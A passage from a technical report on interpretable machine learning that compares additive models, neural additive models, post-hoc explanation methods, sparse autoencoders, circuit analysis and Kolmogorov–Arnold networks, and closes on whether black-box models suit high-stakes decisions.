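| The same with ten pairs | 1 or 2 | 10 curves and 10 heat maps |
| Additive model with all pairs, 100 inputs | 1 or 2 | 100 curves and 4,950 heat maps |
| 1,000 trees of depth six, one term per leaf | up to 6 | up to 64,000 leaves, each with up to six conditions |
| Gaussian kernel machine | all | one term per support vector |

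A reader could examine any one of the 4,950 heat maps in the fourth row, but could hardly take in the whole model. Explainable boosting machines can also become too large to read. *Explainable Boosting Machines with Sparsity* (2023) points out that they keep a curve for every input, including irrelevant ones, whereas ordinary boosted trees can ignore irrelevant inputs.

### How much accuracy additivity costs

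Lou and colleagues compared models on ten data sets, taking the error of a purely additive model as 1. Linear models averaged 1.52 on regression tasks and 1.79 on classification. Adding terms for pairs of variables lowered the additive model's error to 0.84 on regression and 0.81 on classification, nearly as low as the 0.83 and 0.79 of random forests. But the models for five of the data sets contained 1,000 pairs each, so the experiment doesn't show that a model short enough to read would have been as accurate.

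Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (November 2026) ran a much larger comparison in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, using the 300 tabular datasets in the public benchmark TALENT. They built an additive model from splines with 4, 16 and 64 knots, included every pair of inputs, and trained all the weights by backpropagation. It ranked seventh of 32 models on both two-class and multi-class problems and 11th of 29 on regression, just outside the top third they claim. They did not tune its settings, so tuning might improve these ranks.

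They also tested the model on shifted data. They used a search algorithm to find a compact region in the middle of the training inputs that a simple model trained on the remaining data predicted badly. They removed the examples in that region from the training data and used them as the test set. An additive model may have an advantage here, because a hole in the joint distribution of ten inputs need not leave a gap in the range of any one of them. Each curve, and most of each heat map, may still have data.

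The comparison with LightGBM, a boosted-tree program, used R², the share of variance explained. R² is negative when a model does worse than predicting the mean. On 18 of 22 data sets, the shift reduced R² less for the additive model than for LightGBM. On average, the additive model's R² fell by 0.25 less, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.49. Two data sets account for much of this difference, and without them the average is 0.10.

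The choice of data sets matters even more. Dimitriadis and colleagues left out those on which both models had a negative R² after the shift. On two of these, R² fell to −111 and −232 for the additive model but only to about −5.5 for LightGBM. Including those two would turn the additive model's average advantage of 0.25 into a deficit of 13.6. The additive model usually predicted better after the shift, but its worst failures were far worse. A tree predicts averages of nearby labels, and a boosted sum of trees seldom predicts far outside their range, while a spline or a product of splines can take extreme values where it has no data. Anyone using such a model should therefore plot where the training data lie and distrust the parts of a curve or heat map that have no data.

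### Networks inside the curves

An additive model can also use composition only within its individual curves. *Neural Additive Models* (Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues, 2020) gives each input its own small network and trains all the networks together by backpropagation. The prediction is the sum of their outputs, so a plot of each network's output shows its entire contribution, however many layers it has.

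The model scored 0.830 at predicting deaths in intensive care (higher is better), compared with 0.832 for an unrestricted network, 0.844 for XGBoost and 0.791 for logistic regression. On California house prices, its error was 14% higher than the unrestricted network's, presumably because the effect of latitude depends on longitude.

A separate network for every input requires many weights, and the curves can vary between training runs. Radenovic, Dubey and Mahajan, in *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability*, train one network that turns a single number into 100 basis functions, h₁ to h₁₀₀, and share these among all the inputs:

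fᵢ(xᵢ) = Σ aᵢₖhₖ(xᵢ)

Only the weights aᵢₖ differ between inputs. For 100 inputs this takes about 73,000 parameters, compared with 640,000 for separate networks. The curves also varied less across 100 random starts on the housing data, with an average standard deviation of 0.20, compared with 0.99 for separate networks. The separate networks' curves varied most where data were scarce. A plot from a single training run can therefore show details that another run would not reproduce.

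The table gives the error for house prices (lower is better) and scores for the other tasks (higher is better). The loan score is AUROC, and the last two columns are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | House prices | Loan repayment | Forest cover | Bird species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.735 | 0.791 | 72.5 | 39.3 |
| Explainable boosting, no pairs | 0.559 | 0.799 | 73.9 | |
| Neural additive | 0.572 | 0.799 | 73.6 | 41.9 |
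| Neural basis | 0.564 | 0.805 | 73.7 | 42.3 |
| Neural basis with pairs | 0.478 | 0.803 | 89.1 | 46.8 |
| XGBoost | 0.443 | 0.793 | 88.6 | |
| Unrestricted network | 0.501 | 0.794 | 96.9 | 45.8 |

On the loan data, which have only about 7,000 training examples, the additive models were more accurate than both unrestricted models. On forest cover, adding terms of two inputs raised accuracy by 15 points, but the model was still 8 points behind the unrestricted network. Adding terms of three inputs raised accuracy to 96.3%, but Radenovic and colleagues concede that such terms are too hard to visualise to count as interpretable. They say that pairs were enough to match or beat the unrestricted models on six of their seven data sets, but they overlook XGBoost's lower error on house prices.

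The bird task has 278 inputs, so a model that includes every pair of them has 38,503 heat maps. The inputs are scores for visible features such as orange legs or striped wings, which a deep image network and a set of linear classifiers compute from each photograph. A curve can show how the score for orange legs affects the predicted species, but not how the image network produced that score.

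## Interpreting a composed network

The score for orange legs in the bird model came from a deep image network. Anyone with the file can print that network's weights, as they could a regression's, but no weight in an early layer has a fixed effect on the output. In a regression that predicts house prices in thousands, a coefficient of 2 on floor area adds 2,000 to the predicted price for every extra square metre, whatever the house.

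### A weight has no effect of its own

In the backpropagation example, p = ReLU(x − 1) and q = ReLU(2 − x) feed r = ReLU(p + 2q − 1) and s = ReLU(0.5p + q + 1), and the output is 2r + 0.5s. Raising the weight on x inside p from 1 to 1.1 raises the prediction at x = 3 from 3 to 3.675, but doesn't change it at x = 0.5, where p is inactive. If the output weight of r were −2 instead of 2, the same change would lower the prediction at x = 3 by 0.525. The effect of this weight, including its sign, therefore depends on the later layers and on the input.

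Reordering hidden units or rescaling a ReLU unit, as we saw earlier, changes the weights but not the predictions. These three versions of the XOR network are therefore the same function:

| Version | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 × ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | −2 × ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) |
| Units swapped | −2 × ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | 1 × ReLU(x₁ + x₂) |
| First unit rescaled | 0.01 × ReLU(100x₁ + 100x₂) | −2 × ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) |

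The rescaling works because ReLU(cz) equals c·ReLU(z) for any positive c. The units in a layer of ten can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and each ReLU unit can have any positive scale. So a large weight does not indicate importance, since the 100s in the last row accomplish no more than the 1s in the first row.

Because of these symmetries, averaging the weights of two networks need not average their predictions, as averaging coefficients does for two regressions on the same basis. If we average the first two rows of the table, both units get the constant −0.5 and the output weight −0.5, and the network becomes −ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5). Both original networks were exact, but this one is wrong at three of the four points. It predicts −0.5 at (0,1) and (1,0), where the answer is 1, and −1.5 at (1,1), where the answer is 0. The symmetries also make standard errors for single inner weights hard to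 interpret, because retraining can move a computation to a different unit.

### Explaining the network from outside

One response is to ignore the weights and treat the network as a function to query. Three common methods do this.

**Partial dependence** shows how the average prediction changes with one input, j. Its value at v is the average prediction when input j is set to v in every row of the data and the other inputs keep their observed values.

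**Local linear surrogates** explain the network's prediction for a single case. The best-known method, LIME, makes random changes to the case, records the network's prediction for each altered version, and fits a linear regression to these predictions, giving more weight to versions closer to the original.

**Shapley values** divide one prediction among the inputs. The expected prediction starts at the average and changes as the inputs are revealed one at a time. An input's Shapley value is the change when it is revealed, averaged over all possible orders. The values add up exactly to the difference between this prediction and the average one. An exact calculation has to consider every subset of the inputs, more than a million for 20 inputs, so programs such as SHAP use sampling or shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

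For an additive model, partial dependence recovers each shape function up to a constant. Interactions are harder to interpret. The table shows the results of applying the three methods to x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. The four XOR points are equally common, and the surrogate is fitted in a very small neighborhood around each case.

| | Case (1, 0), prediction 1 | Case (1, 1), prediction 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence at x₁ = 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
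| Shapley values of x₁ and x₂ | 0.25 and 0.25 | −0.25 and −0.25 |
| Surrogate's slopes for x₁ and x₂ | 1 and −1 | −1 and −1 |

Partial dependence is 0.5 at x₁ = 0 as well, so its plot is flat, like an additive model's curves for XOR. The Shapley values split the joint effect equally. The slopes give the effect of a small change. Each calculation is correct, but the three methods give different numbers for "the effect of x₁".

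In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) propose a way to score such explanations. If an explanation describes how a model uses its inputs, one should be able to rebuild the model's predictions from it. They take each input's effect from the explanation, add the effects without fitting any weights, and compare the result with the model's predictions on new data. They first average Shapley values and surrogates over cases with similar values of the input, because these methods apply to single cases.

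The experiments used 13 tabular data sets and four kinds of black box: random forests, boosted trees, support vector machines and ordinary neural networks. The middle column below gives the share of the variance in the black box's predictions that each explanation reproduces. The last column shows how well each predictor ranks the real outcomes in the classification tasks.

| Predictor | Black box's variance reproduced | AUROC |
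|---|---|---|
| Black boxes, average of the four kinds | | 0.917 |
| Additive spline model fitted to the labels | | 0.900 |
| Sum of Shapley effects | 0.80 | 0.895 |
| Sum of partial dependence curves | 0.70 | 0.890 |
| Linear model | | 0.883 |
| Sum of surrogate effects | 0.54 | 0.845 |

Much of the surrogates' low score comes from LIME's penalty on its slopes, which makes the effects too small. Refitting one multiplier per input raised the share from 0.54 to 0.76. Whether partial dependence curves or Shapley values score higher depends on the data. Selbæk and Hammer prove that when the inputs are independent, the sum of partial dependence curves is the best additive summary of any model. That sum slightly beat the Shapley values in each of five simulated designs with independent inputs.

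Real inputs are seldom independent, so partial dependence evaluates the model on cases that hardly exist, such as large old houses in a town where all the large houses are new. When simulated inputs had a correlation of 0.85, the partial dependence curves reproduced about 90% of the variance of the tree models but only 54% of the neural network's. Selbæk and Hammer suspect that the network's predictions become inaccurate where it has no data, while a tree's predictions stay within the range of its leaf values, but they did not test this. They also left out one real data set on which the curves failed so badly for one model that it would have dominated the averages.

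An AUROC of 0.895 is only 0.012 above the linear model's 0.883 and 0.022 below the black boxes' 0.917. These explanations all add up effects of single inputs, so none of them could score much above the spline model's 0.900. The black boxes score higher mainly because they also use interactions between inputs, which these explanations cannot show.

The scores used to evaluate explanations also need testing. Selbæk and Hammer deliberately damaged explanations and checked whether existing scores got worse. Two popular scores, which are better for explanations that concentrate on few inputs, improved after the damage about two times in three.

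### More features than units

To see how inputs interact in a network, one has to examine its hidden units. In the family-tree network of 1986, one hidden unit separated English people from Italian ones and another encoded generations. Interpreting a network would be slow but straightforward if every unit had one such meaning, but in large networks many units respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction across several units.

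Two numbers can hold three features this way. Let A, B and C point in directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A later unit reads a feature by taking the dot product of the layer's values with that feature's direction and applying a ReLU.

| Features present | Values in the layer | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
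| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

When only one feature is present, the readings are exact because the ReLU removes the negative interference. When A and B occur together, both readings fall by half. Superposition therefore suits features that rarely occur together, and most topics rarely appear in the same sentence. Superposition also makes single units hard to interpret, because one unit can respond to several features, as the first number here does to all three.

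A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the directions. It is a small network trained on the values h that a layer produces, and it rewrites them as

h ≈ b + Σ aⱼdⱼ, where aⱼ = ReLU(eⱼ·h + cⱼ)

The dⱼ are learned directions, usually many more than the layer has units, and the aⱼ say how strongly each one is present. Training minimises

‖h − b − Σ aⱼdⱼ‖² + λ Σ aⱼ

The second term pushes most of the aⱼ to zero. The directions dⱼ must have a fixed length. Otherwise, because of the same rescaling symmetry as before, training could double every dⱼ and halve every aⱼ, lowering the penalty without changing the sum.

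The result is a weighted sum of basis directions, much like the regressions at the start of this report. The next layer first multiplies h by a matrix, so each direction contributes separately to that layer's weighted sums. But in a regression the basis functions are simple formulas such as x², while each aⱼ depends on the input through all the layers below. Researchers therefore have to infer what aⱼ means, usually by looking at the examples on which it is largest and then changing it to see what happens to the output.

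The penalty also influences which directions the method finds. In the table, A and B together produce (0.5, 0.87), a vector of length 1. Describing it as A plus B incurs a penalty of 2λ, while a fourth direction for "A and B" would incur only λ. The penalty therefore favors adding that direction when the autoencoder has room for four, even though the layer was built from three. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, notes a growing belief that such lists of features may be incomplete and non-canonical, meaning there is no single correct list.

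Checking a method is easier when researchers already know the features. Lin used networks that add two whole numbers a and b and give the remainder after division by 29. In one of them the hidden units square their weighted sums, and earlier work had established what it learns. The first layer turns the numbers into waves such as cos(2πka/29) and cos(2πkb/29). Squaring the sum of two waves produces the product 2 cos u cos v, which equals cos(u + v) + cos(u − v), so the network now has waves in a + b. For each candidate answer q, the output adds up

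cos(2πk(a + b − q)/29)

over k from 1 to 14. The total is 14 for the right answer and −0.5 for every other, and the unwanted waves roughly cancel.

To look for these features, Lin computed the eigenvectors of the trained network's neural tangent kernel, which are the main patterns of similarity among the inputs. The 56 strongest eigenvectors almost exactly spanned the waves in a and in b, and the next 56 did the same for the waves in a + b and a − b. On Gemma-3-270M, a small language model, the same method matched grammatical features better than a standard analysis of the layer's values did. This evidence is weaker because nobody knows which features the language model uses.

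### Circuits and interventions

Knowing a layer's features does not show how the network uses them, so researchers look for a circuit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) defines a circuit as a part of the network, made of units and connections, with at least one path from input to output. To explain a behaviour, a circuit should reproduce it without the rest of the network.

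Researchers test whether chosen units affect a network's output by overwriting their values while the network runs and observing the output. Correlation alone is not enough to establish this effect.

| Intervention | What replaces a unit's value |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 |
| Mean ablation | its average over other inputs |
| Resampling | its value on a different input |
| Patching | its value on an input picked for the comparison |

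Patching also yields a score for how much of a behaviour a circuit explains. Choose two inputs that differ in one relevant respect, and let m measure how strongly the model prefers the answer that suits the first. Then run the model on the second input, but copy the circuit's values from the first. The score, called faithfulness, is

(m with the circuit patched − m on the second input) / (m on the first input − m on the second input)

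If the preference is 4 on the first input, −1 on the second and 3.5 after patching, faithfulness is 4.5/5, or 90%. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this score to study how four language models distinguish living things from objects. It keeps the smallest circuit that recovers at least 85% of the behaviour.

Some of the clearest circuits come from networks trained to be easy to interpret. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) trains models with most of their weights forced to zero. Across a set of simple tasks, their circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models with a similar training loss. Removing only a circuit's few units severely damaged performance, so these circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds explanations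 for many single weights in such models. The same procedure did not work for dense models, in which one weight can take part in many circuits.

### When several circuits explain the same behaviour

Zeroing a group of units can have a large effect even if the units carry little information about the specific input. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, picked 12 units in a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, that mattered for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random units did almost nothing. This is the usual evidence that a group of units matters, but replacing the 12 values with those from other capital questions also did almost nothing. The units had nearly the same values for every question, so they acted more like the constant in a regression than like knowledge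 about a particular capital.

Yavuz then tested three small models on two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* through Simba to the answer Scar. Copying the values of 12 units from the one-step question, whose answer in this example is Simba, made the models prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. Copying the values of random units never had this effect. But copying values from an unrelated question also removed most of the preference for the right answer, so part of the effect is disruption.

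Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 units. For the *Lion King* question, four units were enough to reverse the preference in one model, and seven and eight in the others. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no unit in common could each reverse the preference alone. "These 12 units store the answer" would be a poor description of such a result, because either subset would have supported the same claim.

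Méloux and colleagues show how many interpretations can fit a single network, using networks small enough to search completely. They trained one with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR. It contained 85 different circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. They found an average of 536 consistent ways to interpret each circuit as a set of logic gates, or more than 45,000 in all.

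The XOR network from the beginning of this report shows where multiple readings come from. Its first unit takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four inputs. If we count 1 and above as "true", the unit computes OR. If we count only 2 as "true", it computes AND. Only the OR reading explains the network's output, because the second unit already computes AND, and XOR cannot be determined from AND alone. Extra units remove such constraints. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number but still left many explanations.

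These were toy networks, and it is less clear what happens in large ones. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds that circuits with different structures can be functionally interchangeable in language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. If so, the variety may be harmless, as with two orderings of the same hidden units. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven choices that an analyst could reasonably make either way, and finds that the resulting circuits are not interchangeable.

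Faithfulness scores do not always identify the better of two circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of equal size that the same search method found for the same task. Faithfulness sometimes ranked a circuit above another that behaved better on new examples. In those cases, choosing by faithfulness would have discarded a better circuit that the search had already found.

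Méloux and colleagues also consider the objection that an explanation need not be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different quantities but make the same predictions, and they do not have to choose between them. By this standard, an explanation is good if it lets people predict and control the network. That is reasonable for an engineer who wants to switch off a behaviour, but it does not help someone who needs to know which of two incompatible explanations is true.

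### Composing readable parts

Another approach is to build the network from parts that a person can read. *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) describes the best-known design of this kind. A Kolmogorov–Arnold network, or KAN, replaces the weight on every connection with a learned curve, often a spline, and each unit only adds up what it receives:

hⱼ = Σᵢ φⱼᵢ(xᵢ)

A single layer is therefore a set of additive models. The next layer applies new curves to their outputs, which lets the network express interactions. For inputs of 0 and 1, XOR equals (x₁ − x₂)². A KAN can compute it with three curves: one leaves x₁ unchanged, one reverses the sign of x₂, and one squares the sum of those two results. A reader could quickly understand all three plots.

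But composition brings back some of the ambiguity. Doubling the two inner curves and replacing the square z² with z²/4 leaves every prediction unchanged, so the scale of an inner curve can't be interpreted without the curve that follows it. Turning curves into formulas is also fragile. According to *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026), fitting a formula such as a·sin(bx + c) + d to each curve separately can end in a poor local minimum. A wrong formula in an early layer then distorts the inputs to every later layer.

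Alves and Vicente (2026), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Small Language Models*, tested legibility on a larger scale. They put KAN layers into a language model with about ten million parameters and reconstructed all 884,736 curves. Each curve is a spline, and the grid size controls how finely it can bend. Alves and Vicente then checked whether the 50 most active curves in each layer closely matched one of six simple formulas, such as a cubic or a sigmoid.

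| Grid size | Active curves that match a simple formula | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97% | 0.288 |
| 5 | 18.7% | 0.312 |
| 10 | 13.3% | 0.371 |

At grid size 2, each curve is a combination of only six fixed functions, so it is almost bound to be simple. Even in an untrained network, 63% of the curves had matches. Training made the curves simpler, but most of their apparent legibility came from the coarse grid. There are also 884,736 curves, too many for anyone to read however simple each one is. The curves did help identify connections the network could do without, since removing the least active 20 to 25% barely raised the loss. Alves and Vicente could prune an ordinary network about as much when they used the activity of its units to choose which to remove.

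The accuracy of KANs has been the subject of contradictory reports. Yu, Yu and Wang (2024), in *KAN or MLP*, gave both kinds of network the same number of parameters or operations. KANs did better only at representing symbolic formulas, and ordinary networks caught up there once they used spline activations. The results of 2026 are mixed:

- *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?* (2026) finds KANs more accurate than ordinary networks on 9 of 12 structured data sets.
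- *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks Applied to Materials Property Prediction* (2026) finds untuned KANs slightly worse on average than random forests. On one data set, about the embrittlement of reactor steel, small KANs gave readable formulas.
- *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026) finds an ordinary network slightly but consistently better, though it was much larger and took longer to train.
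- Alves and Vicente find no consistent difference on tests of grammar, where four designs scored between 62.4% and 63.1% over ten training runs each.

Part of the disagreement comes from the baselines. *Neural variational Skyrmions as a topological benchmark* (2026) compares the two designs on a physics problem in which lower energy is better. The KAN's energy was 0.0009 lower than that of an ordinary network with default settings. The difference shrank to less than 0.0001 when the ordinary network had a different activation and a tuned learning rate, and which design did better then depended on whether training was measured in steps or seconds. KANs are also slower at present. In Alves and Vicente's measurements on a graphics processor, two KAN-style layers took about five times as long as an ordinary layer with nearly the same amount of arithmetic.

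Li (2026), in *Compositional Function Networks*, starts from parts with known formulas, such as sine waves, polynomials and bell curves. A designer chains them, runs them side by side, or uses one function to determine which of the others applies, and gradient descent fits their parameters. Given noisy data from 2 sin(1.5t + 0.785), the method recovered an amplitude of 1.999, a frequency of 1.500 and a phase of 0.786. But Li had specified in advance that the model was a single sine wave. Specifying the form is useful in physics, where theory often supplies it, but much less useful for loan records.

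Li also reports 96.24% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 photographs, similar to strong conventional networks. The model is a hybrid with convolutions, batch normalisation and an attention mechanism, and Li concedes that these make it harder to interpret. Even the version for tabular data passes its readable functions through a hidden layer of 64 ordinary ReLU units. That version scored 98.7% on a breast cancer data set, against 97.4% for an explainable boosting machine, but the test set had only 114 cases, so the difference is one or two patients. Li ran all these tests, and nobody else seems to have repeated them.

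### Whether to use black boxes for high-stakes decisions

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people making decisions with serious consequences should use a model they can read instead of explaining one they cannot. Selbæk and Hammer discuss her argument but lean toward the opposite view. On their data, the black boxes were more accurate than the spline model (0.917 against 0.900), and explanations of the black boxes revealed nearly as much about the outcome as the spline model did. They suggest that one can therefore keep the extra accuracy and lose little of what the readable model would have shown.

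The difference of 0.017 in AUROC means 17 more correctly ordered pairs of cases in every 1,000, which could matter a great deal for a diagnosis. But it may overstate how much performance a readable model gives up, because the spline model had no interaction terms. In the previous section's comparisons, adding interactions between pairs of inputs closed much of the gap to black boxes but left more plots to read. Only one of the four black boxes behind the 0.017 figure was a neural network, so the figure doesn't measure what composition gains.

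The same results give Rudin's side a stronger reply. An additive model consists of its curves, so they give the actual reasons for each prediction. The best explanations in the study reproduced 80% of the black boxes' variance, and the remaining 20% includes the interactions that made the black boxes more accurate. If a bank uses a black box because it catches cases that a simple model misses, the simple explanation is most likely to be wrong in those cases. An applicant who was refused a loan might correct the income figure that the explanation gave as the reason and be refused again.

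Explaining a network's internal workings does not yet solve this problem. *Explanation Multiplicity* considers a company that files a circuit with a regulator as evidence of how its model works. If several defensible analyses give different circuits, the company can choose the one that looks best, and the regulator has no easy way to object. Coefficients and shape functions also leave room for choice, as the example with x₃ and x₅ showed, but the regulator can at least recompute every prediction from the published curves.

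Selbæk and Hammer accept that their scores cannot settle questions such as whether a person can contest a decision. How important these questions are depends on the use. A hospital that ranks scans for a radiologist to check may care mostly about missed tumours, and no additive model of pixels performs nearly as well as a network on that task. For a loan or parole decision based on a table of 20 columns, a readable model is a real alternative, and someone who prefers the black box should be able to show how many errors it avoids.
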